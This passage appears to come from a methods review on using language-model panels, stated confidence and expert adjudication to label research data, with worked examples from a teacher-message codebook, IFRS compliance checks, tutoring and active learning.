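| *Special Education (IEP)* | 0.53 between people and models | 64% | 64% |
| *ELA Skills Development* | 0.48 between people | 30% | 61% |
| *Inquiry and Deep Questions* | 0.15 between people and models | 23% | 65% |
| *Tiered Scaffolding* | low | 86% | 27% |

*Special Education (IEP)* concerns the individual education plans that American schools write for students with disabilities. People and models mostly applied it to the same messages, and where they differed, the expert favored neither. Measuring agreement alone would have led to the same conclusion.

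Human coders agreed with one another fairly well, for this codebook, on *ELA Skills Development*, which covers English language arts (reading and writing). The expert still endorsed the models' contested uses of the code twice as often as the humans'. *Entire Lesson Planning* and *Unit Planning* look similar. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) had already warned education researchers about shared error among coders in *Modernizing Ground Truth*. In their example, coders who measured student engagement by counting raised hands would have excellent agreement but miss every student who was quietly following. Three of the same researchers had argued in *Beyond Agreement* (2025) that agreement should not be the main proof of label quality, and Liu and colleagues present their own study as evidence for that position.

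They attribute this to the human coders sharing a conservative reading of these codes and using them too sparingly. The figures fit this explanation only in part. Coders who were merely too cautious should have been right most of the time when they did apply a code, yet the expert endorsed only 30% of their contested uses. Selection explains some of this, because a model would probably also have coded the clear cases, which would then not be contested. But the same selection applies to the models' contested uses, and the expert endorsed 61% of those. The human coders may have applied different criteria, not just stricter ones.

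The "consensus" among people is only partial. At a similarity of 0.48, two people who each used the code on 100 messages would have about 65 of those messages in common. The study shows that the expert often preferred the model on codes where people tend to agree, which is indirect evidence of shared error among the people. It does not show the expert overturning a particular label on which two people had agreed, because each human–model pair set one person's codes against one model's.

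*Inquiry and Deep Questions* is one of twelve codes on which human and model coders rarely agreed and the expert preferred the models' coding. They disagreed mostly because the models applied this code where the people had not. The expert sided with the people on *Tiered Scaffolding*, which the models applied too freely, and rejected almost three quarters of the models' contested uses. *Tiered Scaffolding* and similar codes, such as *Generate Summative Assessments* (tests that grade what students have learned), depend on a purpose that the teacher left unstated.

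The paper's introduction also mentions the possibility of codes on which people and models overlapped moderately and the expert endorsed neither. Those would be errors shared by people and models, but none of the four patterns is an example.

### Routing by code

The pipelines described so far route single items. Liu and colleagues use the expert's judgements to route whole codes, deciding once for each code who should apply it to the entire collection:

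- Six codes go to the models, because people and models overlapped by more than 0.40 and the expert endorsed the models' uses about as often as the people's, or more often. *Grading* and *Special Education (IEP)* are among them. Two of the six still get a light human check.
- Sixteen go to the models with human review of the labels about which a model is unsure. Overlap on these was between 0.20 and 0.40.
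- Twelve go to the models despite low overlap, because the expert preferred the models' uses.
- Fifteen stay with people, whose uses the expert endorsed two to five times as often.

The expert works only once, on a sample, so the expert's workload doesn't grow with the collection. The drawback is that nobody later checks the individual messages on which a model misused *Grading*. A code assigned to the models can also have a fairly high error rate. *Entire Lesson Planning* is one of the six codes assigned to the models, although the expert endorsed only 56% of their contested uses of it, compared with 32% of the human coders'.

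The plan may also save less labour than it seems to. A person looking for fifteen codes still has to read every message, and saves only the effort of considering the other 57. To skip messages, the team would need a model to predict which ones might carry a human-only code, and models judge those codes badly. Splitting a message between two coders is also awkward because, according to Liu and colleagues, the decision to assign one code can depend on how a coder reads others.

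The allocation of particular codes rests on little data. The median code had 18 contested pairs. If nine of them involved a person's use and nine a model's, and the expert had no leaning, a result as lopsided as three endorsements out of nine against six out of nine would still occur about one time in three. That is roughly the gap for *ELA Skills Development*. A gap as wide as the one for *Tiered Scaffolding* would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, but with more than 70 codes, about one gap that wide would be expected by chance. The evidence for *Unit Planning* is weaker still, since it includes only three contested uses by people, none of which the expert endorsed. Liu and colleagues call the individual percentages indicative.

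The expert also chose between whole sets of codes and did not judge codes individually. If the expert chose *Grading* and *Unit Planning* over *Grading* and *Tiered Scaffolding*, that choice would count for *Unit Planning* and against *Tiered Scaffolding*, even if only one of those two codes influenced the expert.

The paper assigns only 49 of the 72 codes to the four groups, leaving 23 unassigned. It also lists *Unit Planning* both among the six codes with an overlap above 0.40 and among those between 0.20 and 0.40.

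### Stated confidence as a filter

For the sixteen codes with human review, the plan depends on how well each model's stated confidence identifies its doubtful labels. Liu and colleagues grouped the labels by confidence and checked how often a human coder had assigned the same code. Across all models, 66% of labels with a confidence of 0.9 or above matched a human coder's, compared with 29% of those below 0.7.

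Claude Opus 4.8 gave the most useful confidence scores. Its agreement with people rose steadily from 17% in its lowest confidence band to 83% at 0.9 and above. GPT-4o's scores were also informative, with agreement rising from 27% to 64%, but none exceeded 0.9, so a cut-off there would send all its labels for review. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave fewer than 9% of its labels a confidence below 0.7, and its agreement with people hardly changed between 0.5 and 0.9, so a cut-off anywhere in that range would select labels for review almost at random.

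One remedy for GPT-4o is to drop the fixed cut-off and review, say, the least confident fifth of each model's labels. That would not help with Gemini Flash, because its confidence scores below 0.9 barely separate better labels from worse ones.

This test of confidence counts a label as good when a human coder assigned the same code, a standard that the rest of the paper argues against. If a model confidently applies *Inquiry and Deep Questions* where no person did, the test counts this as a miss, although the expert usually sided with the model in such cases. The paper could also have tested confidence against the expert's 855 judgements.

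Results vary at least as much when models are judged against other standards. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* compared the stated confidence of 19 language models with benchmark labels on 15 tasks. The table gives medians across tasks for four of the newer models at the same 0.9 cut-off. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

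| Model | Labels at 0.9 or above | Accuracy of those labels | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5% | 94% | 0.075 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26% | 86% | 0.066 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 74% | 0.233 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86% | 64% | 0.333 |

People would review about nine in ten labels with Sonnet 5 and one in seven with Luna, but more than a third of the labels left unreviewed with Luna would be wrong. A manager who chose the model that needed the least review would therefore choose Luna, the worst of the four.

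A team also cannot assume that a newer model will have better-calibrated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested question answering rather than annotation, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. It measured the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. A model that guessed among four options and reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and the worst by far was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, behind older models from the same company. Flash-Lite mostly stated either about 25% or more than 80%.

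The decision-model study recommends labelling a small validation set for each concept before trusting any cut-off. For the teachers' codebook, this would mean checking each of the sixteen review codes separately.

### One expert and one codebook

A single person made all 855 judgements, and another expert might have judged many of the pairs differently. Nakamura and colleagues asked five political scientists to code texts within their own specialisms. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the ten texts per study where the models agreed most, and 60% of the time on the ten where the models disagreed most. Two people choosing yes-or-no labels by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Thomas and colleagues describe a similar case in teaching, where one experienced teacher might code a tutor's hint as effective scaffolding and another as giving away the answer. They regard both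 readings as defensible.

An expert who chose at random would also have split the pairs evenly between people and models, but would be unlikely to prefer Opus so much more often than Haiku. Random errors by the expert would still pull every model's win rate towards 50%. If the expert agreed with a panel of peers on 80% of pairs, and the disagreements were unrelated to whether a person or a model wrote the code, the panel would prefer Opus to the people in about 65% of pairs, not 58.8%, and Haiku in about 29%, not 37.3%. Overall, the panel would prefer the people's codes in 52.5% of pairs, which is still close to even.

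A consistent bias in the expert's judgments would do more damage, and it could plausibly have come from how the coders were prepared. The three human coders had discussed borderline cases and recorded their decisions in their own protocol. The models had only the codebook, and the expert had not taken part in the calibration. If the expert also relied only on the written definitions, the expert and the models would tend to interpret a vague definition the same way, and the human coders would appear wrong for following a convention they had agreed on. The fault would then lie in the codebook, which should have included the convention. Liu and colleagues accept that a different expert might have sided with the human coders.

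Other blind tests have also favoured models. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), four annotators judged pairs of texts that a model's scores and older human-based scores had ranked in opposite orders. When they did not call a tie, they usually sided with the model. This makes it less likely that the expert favoured the model's codes because of a personal quirk, though the task was different.

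Still, a model can look better than people on disputed material for reasons that have little to do with the model. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined summaries of computer code that three people had rated. On the summaries that split the raters, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the pooled human rating much better than the people agreed with one another. But when the researchers put one of the people in the model's place and used the disagreement between the other two to choose the summaries, that person had a lead of about the same size. Some summaries count as disputed only because a rater made a mistake, and anyone whose ratings weren't used to choose the summaries looks more consistent than the raters whose disagreement was.

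The teachers' study did not choose its messages by disagreement between people, so this objection does not apply to its even split. The twelve codes that the study assigns to the models despite low overlap are more open to it. A fourth trained person, coding the same messages and judged by the same expert, might also have done better than the original three on some of these codes. The 85 pairs between people are too few to check this for each code.

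The results come from one codebook, with many more codes than most projects use, and from models that already have successors. A team with other material or a newer model would have to repeat the test, which takes a lot of the expert's time. With about 100 decided pairs per model, the margins of error were ten percentage points either way. The test would need nearly 800 decided pairs per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from an even split.

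## Labelling financial reports: sending experts the items on which models split

In the teachers' study, people had to code every message before anyone could compare their codes with the models'. A project can avoid much of that work if several models label everything and people see only the items on which the models disagree. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this on company accounts in *IFRS Compliance Verification*. International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) are the accounting rules that listed companies in Canada and many other countries follow. To check accounts against these rules, auditors must match scattered passages to hundreds of detailed requirements.

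Each item pairs one requirement with one paragraph from a company's accounts. The coder decides whether the paragraph complies with the requirement, does not comply, or falls outside its scope, as a paragraph about revenue does when the requirement is about leases. The team drew 4,000 paragraphs at random from 329 sets of accounts, mostly from small and mid-sized Canadian companies. A search program found the five requirements closest to each paragraph, which made 20,000 pairs.

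GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all old models now, labelled every pair from the same instructions for roughly $60 in total. All three agreed on 11,161 pairs, split two to one on 8,795, and gave three different labels on 44. The unanimous pairs went into the dataset without human review. The other 8,839, or 44%, went to people who could not see the models' labels.

### Who labelled the splits

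Three junior analysts did nearly all the work. Each labelled a separate share of roughly 3,000 pairs, so only one analyst read each pair in 98% of the queue.

The exception was a common set of 163 pairs, which included all 44 three-way splits. All three analysts labelled 161 of the 163. They were unanimous on 81, split two to one on 75, and gave three different labels on five. On average, two analysts agreed on 65.8% of pairs (Fleiss' kappa 0.39). Two senior specialists reviewed the 80 pairs on which the analysts disagreed and 21 that the analysts had flagged as difficult. Pairs that split two to one were given the analysts' majority label. The seniors settled three of the five pairs with three different labels but had not settled the other two when labelling closed, so the dataset has 8,837 human labels instead of 8,839.

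If the analysts were equally accurate, made independent mistakes, and spread those mistakes evenly over the two wrong labels, agreement of 65.8% would mean that each was right about 80% of the time. Their accuracy on the whole queue is probably higher, because three-way splits make up more than a quarter of the common set and almost none of the rest. Still, the labels used to judge the models are mostly single opinions on difficult material.

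### How often the majority vote was right

On the items where the models disagreed, their majority vote matched the human label 64.1% of the time. The analysts agreed with the lone dissenting model on about 31% of these items and with none of the three on about 5%. Always answering "not applicable" would have matched the human label on 73.9%. Gemini alone matched it on 73.7%, Claude on 67.2% and GPT-4.1 on only 18.3%.

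The table breaks this down by the majority's label. The counts are calculated from the study's label totals, and the last column gives the study's published precision for the majority vote.

| Majority label | Unanimous pairs, no human check | Splits sent to analysts | Analysts gave the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | 6,231 | about 5,530 | 85% |
| Not complied | 4,383 | about 2,990 | 23% |
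| Complied | 547 | about 325 | 79% |
| All | 11,161 | 8,839 | 64% |

Most of the items in the expert queue were there because GPT-4.1 tended to answer "not complied". It gave that answer on 95.5% of the splits, including about 5,400 where Claude and Gemini both answered "not applicable". The instructions may have encouraged this. They told the models to mark a passage as non-compliant if it lacked any required disclosure, and a paragraph about revenue will lack the disclosures required for leases. The instructions also offered "not applicable" for irrelevant requirements, but did not tell the models to decide relevance first.

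A panel of just Claude and Gemini would have sent the analysts about 3,200 pairs. On most of the extra pairs that GPT-4.1 added, the analysts confirmed the label Claude and Gemini shared, but on roughly 800 they rejected it. Without GPT-4.1's dissent, which served as an unplanned spot check, those 800 labels would have passed as agreed items.

The "not complied" row is more worrying. When two models gave this label and the third dissented, the analysts upheld it less than a quarter of the time. Another 4,383 pairs have the label because all three models agreed on it, and no person has looked at any of them. GPT-4.1 used the label so freely that its vote adds little, so the labels on those pairs depend mainly on agreement between Claude and Gemini.

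Cleverer ways of counting the votes helped only a little. Akasukpe and colleagues tried eleven methods that combine the models' answers without any human labels. The most accurate matched 79.1% of the analysts' labels, but it got almost none of the "not complied" pairs right. A classifier trained on the analysts' labels did better, at 82.4%, and it improved mainly because it also read the text of each pair. (That figure may be somewhat flattering. Each paragraph from the accounts appears in up to five pairs, and the team did not keep those pairs together when it divided the data for training and testing.)

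Labels that come only from splits are also a poor basis for judging the models in general. The team used them to estimate how far to trust each model's stated probabilities. A thousand labels made no difference, and 5,000 lowered the combined score (weighted F1, where 1 is perfect) from 0.67 to 0.51. Because every human label came from a hard case, the method discounted Claude's probabilities, which had been the most reliable of the three. Akasukpe and colleagues conclude that the method would need a random sample that included pairs on which all the models agreed.

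### Whether splits mark the hard items

The IFRS data cannot settle this, because no analyst labelled a unanimous pair for comparison. The team notes that "complied" makes up 10.3% of the human labels on the splits but only 4.4% of the models' majority labels across all 20,000 pairs, and takes this as confirmation that disagreement is concentrated around the rare label. However, the two figures come from different labellers as well as different items. The models' majority gave "complied" to 3.7% of the splits and 4.9% of the unanimous pairs. The analysts used the label more often than the models did on the splits, and they might have done so on the unanimous pairs too.

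Nakamura and colleagues provide better evidence. Their 13 models agreed less with a held-out human coder on texts where the other two coders disagreed. Agreement fell from about 0.89 to 0.66 in the seven more reliable tasks and from 0.81 to 0.65 in the seven less reliable ones. In the more reliable tasks, the models also disagreed more with each other on these texts. Their disagreement was about what would result if two of the 13 models dissented on each text, compared with one model on every second text where the two coders agreed.

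The pattern extends to other coders and materials. Nakamura and colleagues also gave 165 crowd workers the ten texts from each task on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The workers disagreed with one another more on the texts that had divided the models. On 825 utterances that experts had already labelled, He and colleagues found that a three-model vote became less accurate as the models disagreed more. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models were less certain about court opinions on the questions that divided human annotators.

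So the items on which models disagree are harder on average, but models also disagree for other reasons. In *Peerify*, the benchmark on claims made in peer reviews, two models disagreed on 41.4% of the objective claims, which a reader can check against the paper, and on 38.2% of the subjective ones. The gap is within chance, but one would expect clearly more disagreement on subjective claims. The team's explanation is that checking an objective claim can mean finding one fact in a long paper, and two models that rely on different passages will reach different answers.

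A model that labels poorly or oddly also causes splits. Nakamura and colleagues advise testing each model on a small human-coded sample and dropping any that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another. GPT-4.1 would probably have failed such a test on the IFRS pairs. Nakamura and colleagues also recommend reading the splits from a pilot and rewriting the codebook before labelling everything. Five thousand splits of the same kind suggest that the codebook lacked an instruction, and adding one sentence about relevance might have removed many of them.

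### Routing by confidence and by consensus

Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of the idea in *CoAnnotating*. They estimated how uncertain a model was about each item, gave the uncertain items to people, and left the rest to the model. The labels were up to 21% better than when they divided the items at random. Random division is a weak baseline, but it is the right first test because a signal that could not beat it would be useless for routing.

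Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, combined models' stated confidence with a measure of disagreement. The items were questions with a few clickable options, which search engines sometimes show in response to a vague query. Crowd workers had rated 1,034 of these items on several five-point scales. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, also rated them and gave a confidence score with each rating. The workflow accepted the models' most common rating if their average confidence was high and their confidence scores varied little. Otherwise it flagged the item for a person.

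Human review was skipped for 45% of the ratings on the task of rating which clarification users would prefer, and for 24% to 30% on the other four tasks. The final labels agreed well with the crowd workers' ratings, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.76 on the preference task.

However, nobody reviewed the flagged items. The program gave each one the crowd workers' rating, and the team then scored the results against those same ratings. Every flagged item therefore counted as correct, and all the mismatches were among the ratings that skipped review. On the preference task, 239 of the roughly 465 accepted ratings, or about half, were mismatches. The same calculation gives between 53% and 71% for the other tasks. Most of the preference mismatches were off by a single point, and such ratings are partly a matter of taste, so calling them all errors would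 be harsh. Still, the good overall score comes largely from the copied labels, which real reviewers would not have reproduced perfectly.

Another weakness of the rule is that it measures the spread in the models' confidence, not in their ratings. If four models gave an item four different ratings, each with 95% confidence, the spread would be zero and the workflow would accept a rating that only one model gave. A project that uses disagreement as a signal should compare the ratings, for example with the vote entropy described earlier.

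Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus*, did compare labels. Two models classified files of computer code, and a third joined when they disagreed. A person reviewed the file if all three differed, or if two agreed with low confidence. The same rule gave very different results on four tasks of increasing difficulty:

| Task | Sent to a person | Accuracy of labels accepted without review | Accuracy of reviewed labels |
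|---|---|---|---|
| Is this JavaScript? | 0% | 99.1% | none reviewed |
| Is this web development? | 6.7% | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| Which of five kinds of web code is it? | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| What new category fits code outside those five? | 67.2% | 83.6% | 96.0% |

As the task gets harder, more items go to human review and the labels that skip review become less accurate. The rule removed all the human work on the JavaScript task, where each model alone was already about 98% accurate. The study reports an overall accuracy of 85.5% on the hardest task, which is inconsistent with the figures for its parts, since they average about 92%. Some of the disagreements on that task were only differences in wording, such as "hardware description" and "HDL programming". Unlike the IFRS analysts, the reviewers could see the models' labels and reasoning, so anchoring may partly explain their agreement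 with the final reference.

### A second round before the last reviewer

A person need not see every split. *Double Triangle Annotation* sends the last reviewer only the disagreements that persist after a first round of human decisions. Its author, Ren Yi, used it to transcribe French directories of doctors from 1887 to 1906. Each entry has fields for the doctor's name, diploma year, notes, address and consulting hours. The procedure has three steps:

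1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL each transcribe the page. A program accepts the fields on which they agree, and a juror settles the rest.
2. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 do the same with a different juror.
3. The program compares the two finished versions, and a final reviewer settles the fields that still differ.

On a test page with 380 fields, one juror ruled on 70 fields, the other on 100, and the final reviewer on 16. The share of wrong words was 4.4% to 14.1% for single models, 3.0% and 0.8% in the two jurors' versions, and 0.3% after the final review. The final review was useful when one juror accidentally left a whole entry blank, because the other juror's version still had it.

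The final reviewer therefore saw 4% of the fields, but people made 186 rulings in total, about one for every two fields. On the full benchmark of 13,595 fields, the jurors made 1,601 and 1,857 rulings and the final reviewer made 991, together about one for every three fields. Some of that reduction came from dropping difficult material. Yi began with 210 columns of print and kept only 60, partly by discarding those on which the models agreed poorly. Discarding columns is a drastic kind of routing, because the hardest items never reach the expert or enter the dataset.

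Yi's case for the method depends on the models' errors being independent. Multiplying the models' error rates gives a shared error rate of at most 0.4% for the first pair and 1% for the second, and about 0.004% for both pairs together. At that rate, the expected number of wrong fields among the 380 is 0.014, but two were wrong.

One case was the name Douvillé, whose accent had printed as a faint dot. Three of the four models left the accent out, and the fourth missed the entry altogether. This was the entry that a juror had left blank, so it did reach the final reviewer, who accepted "Douville". The same person had already accepted that spelling as the second juror.

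The other error never reached the final reviewer. The page has "Taibout", broken by a hyphen at the end of a line, and three models wrote "Taitbout". The first pair agreed on this spelling, and the second juror chose it over the fourth model's "Taihout". Yi attributes the mistake to the hyphen, which looks like a faded letter. But the word appears where the address belongs, and Paris has a rue Taitbout, so the models may have filled in a familiar street name. If so, they share a tendency to complete familiar words, and a clearer scan might not have prevented the error.

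### When neither label is right

The adjudicator in *Peerify* could write a third label when both models were wrong. The models judged every claim twice, once from the discussion between authors and reviewers and once from the paper. The possible labels were "supported", "partially supported", "not supported", and "not determined". When one model answers "supported" and the other "not supported", the right answer may well be "partially supported".

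The two models disagreed on 320 claims in the first round and 341 in the second. The human adjudicator rejected both labels for 26 (8.1%) of these claims in the first round and 35 (10.3%) in the second. In the first round, the adjudicator supplied a third label in 10% of the disputes over subjective claims and 6.5% of those over objective ones.

The right label is more likely to be one that no model chose when a task has more labels. A yes-or-no question has no third answer unless the codebook allows "unclear". The IFRS task had three labels, and on about 5% of the splits (some 420 pairs) the analysts chose one that no model had chosen. They could do this because they worked from the text and the full list of labels. A form that showed only the two competing answers would have left out the right one for those pairs. The senior specialists never settled two pairs, which suggests that adjudicators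 also need the option to leave an item unlabelled.

### What a unanimous panel cannot show

Models in a panel are at particular risk of making the same errors. If they were trained on much of the same text, they can reproduce the same misconception or interpret an instruction the same way, and their unanimous vote is then closer to one independent judgment than to three.

Choosing models from different companies helps. He and colleagues found that labels varied much more between providers than between models from one provider, and that asking a model to imitate particular experts produced little variation. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection.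 Ding gave four GPT and Claude models the same 46 graduate-level science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, they usually repeated it across many attempts, so neither comparing the models nor checking each one's consistency would have flagged the error. The test was small, and Ding describes it as exploratory.

Statistical methods that estimate each model's reliability from its agreement with the others do not solve this problem, because they rate a model that shares the panel's mistakes as reliable. On the IFRS items where the models split, Dawid–Skene, a classic method of this kind, did no better than majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tests 15 models, likewise concludes that no rule for combining answers without outside labels recovers the correct answers found among the models' responses.

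The classifier trained on the analysts' labels agreed with the models' unanimous label on only 66% of the unanimous IFRS pairs, which hints that some of those labels may be wrong. Akasukpe and colleagues are right not to treat this as an error rate, because the classifier's training data included no unanimous pairs. They also found that a search program trained on unanimous labels did about as well as one trained on a smaller number of human labels. This makes the unanimous labels useful for training but doesn't show that they are accurate, because noisy labels can also be useful if there are enough of them. Auditing a sample of 300 unanimous pairs would have added about 3% to the analysts' work.

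## Coding tutoring sessions: expert answers used as in active learning

In the IFRS project, an analyst's ruling on a disputed pair settled only that pair, even though thousands of others involved the same question. A ruling is more useful if it also improves the labels on items that the expert never reads. In active learning, rulings do this by training a model. In a project on mathematics tutoring, He and colleagues instead used experts' answers about disputed cases to rewrite the codebook, and the models then labelled with the new version.

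### Asking for the most useful labels

Active learning grew out of a problem with rare categories. If one news story in a thousand belongs to a category and a person has time to label 500 stories, a random sample has about a 60% chance of containing no example at all. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, proposed a remedy called uncertainty sampling, which is a loop:

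1. Train a first classifier on a handful of labelled examples.
2. Use it to estimate, for every unlabelled item, the probability that the item belongs to the category.
3. Pick the few items with probabilities closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
4. Have a person label them.
5. Retrain on all the labels so far and return to step 2, for as long as the person is willing.

Lewis and Gale tested uncertainty sampling on 319,463 Associated Press headlines and ten rare categories, including Burma, hostages and bonds. Each run began with three examples of the category and added four labels a round for 249 rounds. For most categories, a classifier trained on the resulting 999 labels was about as good as one trained on every headline, or better. Random sampling sometimes needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same quality.

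That famous figure overstates the method's benefit. In six of the ten categories, the full training set produced a worse classifier than the 999 chosen headlines, so the classifier was making poor use of large amounts of data, as Lewis and Gale acknowledge. Nobody labelled headlines during the test, either. The program looked up each answer from the agency's own keywords, which grouped headlines about the civil rights leader Julian Bond and the ornithologist James Bond with those about savings bonds.

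The other classic method uses several models. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky explained it two years earlier in *Query by Committee* with a guessing game. One player thinks of a number between 0 and 1, and the other guesses numbers and is told "higher" or "lower". After ten random guesses, the range that could still contain the number is on average a sixth of its original size. After ten guesses that each halve the range, it is less than a thousandth. The committee method approximates this halving. Several models train on the same labels, and each learns a different rule that fits all of them. The next item to be labeled is one that half the models classify as positive and half as negative, so either answer eliminates about half of the remaining rules.

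The mathematics assumes that some rule of the chosen kind gets every label right, which is rarely true where experts disagree. Seung and colleagues also point out that as the models improve, they disagree less often, so finding the next question takes longer.

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (1999), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, applied the idea to real text and probabilistic models. Their task was part-of-speech tagging, such as deciding whether "hand" is a noun or a verb. They substantially reduced the labelling needed by using a committee of only two versions of the tagger and requesting a label whenever the two disagreed.

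They also show why a committee can select examples to label better than uncertainty sampling with one model. Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time. A model that has seen enough tosses will always predict heads and be wrong 45% of the time. Its uncertainty is nearly as high as it can be, so uncertainty sampling would keep selecting tosses of this coin, although the model would learn nothing more from them. Committee members that had each seen enough tosses would all predict heads, so the committee would select other examples.

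### A better model or a settled label

For adjudication, the advice about the coin is the opposite. A project that needs the right label on every toss should check this coin most closely, because nearly half of its labels are wrong. Yet a panel that always votes "heads" would send none of them to the expert. Active learning seeks the labels that will teach a model most about other items, whereas adjudication is meant to label each item correctly. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan therefore favour examples that are informative about many others, so a document unlike any other is a poor choice for active learning. In an adjudication queue, it deserves review as much as any other item.

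The two practices also differ in how they label items that are not sent to an expert. In the pipelines described so far, an item the first coders agreed on keeps their label. In active learning, an unselected item has no settled label until the trained model supplies one at the end, and each new expert label can change the model's prediction.

Active learning needs variety, because a model learns little more from ten near-copies of an uncertain item than from one. Lewis and Gale limited such repetition by taking half of each batch from items scored just above 0.5 and half from items scored just below, so that identical headlines, which get identical scores, could fill at most half the batch. An adjudicator has to settle every disputed copy, whereas an active learner would have requested labels for only a few dozen of the thousands of IFRS disagreements that GPT-4.1 caused in the same way.

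Most research on active learning has also assumed that the person who answers is always right, an assumption no adjudication project can safely make. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired crowd workers to label 3,000 texts in each of three collections, with nine or ten workers per text. Average accuracy was 74% on news topics, 79% on consumer complaints and 57% on film genres. The team ran eight selection methods on these labels, and none was best throughout. Methods that collected labels from several workers for the same text tended to beat methods designed to pick the single best worker. On film genres, the best model came from a method with repeat labelling that added about four texts a round, three of them correctly labelled. The worst came from a method that added about 28 texts a round,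 fewer than half of them correctly labelled.

Repeat labelling cannot fix a shared error, however. All ten workers mislabelled 89 of the 3,000 news texts. If their mistakes had been independent, there would almost certainly be no such texts. One of the 89 texts is about currency traders being pessimistic about the dollar. Nine workers labelled it "Business" and one "Sports", while the official label is "World". "Business" is a sensible answer, so some of these shared errors are probably mistakes in the official labels.

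Language models can also replace the human expert in active learning. In *Next Generation Active Learning* (2026), a group of small language models labels the training data, and the resulting classifier performs about as well as one trained on human labels. This removes any check from outside the models.

### When to stop, and what to test on

An adjudicator stops when the queue is empty, but an active learner could always ask another question. Lewis and Gale named deciding when to stop as one of the most important problems they had left open. *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022) describes one method, which is to track the model's confidence on a large, representative set of items and stop when that confidence begins to decline. Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021) observe in *Hitting the Target* that comparing such rules on a real project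 takes the extra labels that active learning was meant to save, which makes it awkward to choose among them.

Practitioners mostly use simpler ways to decide when to stop labelling. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language processing, 33 of whom described a recent active-learning project with human annotators. In 39% of those projects, labelling stopped when the budget ran out, and in 30% the team checked the model against a separate set of trusted labels. Only 12% used an automatic rule. Labelling until the budget runs out can waste much of it. In one of Totakura and colleagues' experiments, a news classifier that started with 50 or 100 correct labels improved over ten rounds of buying more, but one that started with 500 hardly improved.

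The trusted labels for that check have to come from somewhere else, because labels collected during active learning make a poor test set. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the 9,000 items it finds easy and 60% of the 1,000 it finds hard. Its accuracy is 91.5%, but a team that tested it only on the hard items sent for labeling would report 60%. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) explains that this happens because active learning deliberately over-samples unusual points. The distortion does less harm in training, where *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that it hurts simple models such as linear regression but can help neural networks.

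The same warning applies to a set of adjudicated disagreements, as the IFRS labels showed. A project can still choose its test items deliberately if it weights them according to how it chose them. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) select items for measuring a model instead of training it, and get better estimates from fewer labels than standard practice does.

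### CrowdAgent: uncertain items, then varied ones

Some recent systems use each expert label both to settle an item and to train a model. *CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) schedules work among a language model, several small trainable models and people. GPT-4o mini first labels every item, and the small models learn from its labels that look reliable. A statistical step then combines each item's labels into one label and a confidence score, using each labeller's record on a hidden set of items with known answers. Items with confidence above 0.99 count as finished.

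When the system needs human labels, it first selects the 10% of the dataset with the lowest confidence. From these candidates, a method called Core-Set picks a varied half, so people label 5% of the dataset in each round. Items that people don't label keep their combined machine label, which later rounds can revise. The process ends when the money or the permitted rounds run out, or when every item is finished.

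One task was to sort 3,585 tweets about disasters into four kinds. The rounds went as follows:

| Rounds | Who labelled | Accuracy of all labels afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Models | 79.3% | |
| 4 | People, about 180 items | 82.2% | +2.9 |
| 5–7 | Models | 83.6% | +1.4 |
| 8 | People, about 180 items | 86.3% | +2.7 |
| 9–10 | Models | 86.4% | +0.2 |
| 11 | People, about 180 items | 89.4% | +2.9 |

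The selection was good at finding mislabeled items. If the human rounds changed only the labels on the items people saw, about 57% of those items had been wrong, compared with 14% to 21% of the whole set at the time. The table also shows that the human labels helped mainly by correcting those items. After the first human round, the models' own rounds added only about 1.5 points in total, so on this task CrowdAgent was mostly an adjudication pipeline.

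On a COVID-19 diagnosis task with 726 cases, CrowdAgent behaved like active learning. People labelled 36 cases, which raised accuracy from 65.6% to 67.6%. A small model then trained on the updated labels, and accuracy rose to 92.7%. At that stage, ordinary active learning with the same number of human labels reached 92.6% with uncertainty sampling and 94.6% with Core-Set, although CrowdAgent finished at 98.2%. Expert labels are probably most useful for training when a small model can learn the task quickly and the language model does badly on its own.

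Two features of the experiments make the savings look larger than a real project should expect. The "human" labels were the datasets' official answers, so they were always scored as correct. If real annotators had been right on 80% of the disaster tweets they saw, final accuracy would have been about three points lower. The hidden set also held 897 tweets with known labels, a quarter of the size of the main set, and these are not counted in the 15% that people labelled. A team without labels left over from a similar project would have to pay for those too.

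### Six models and an early codebook

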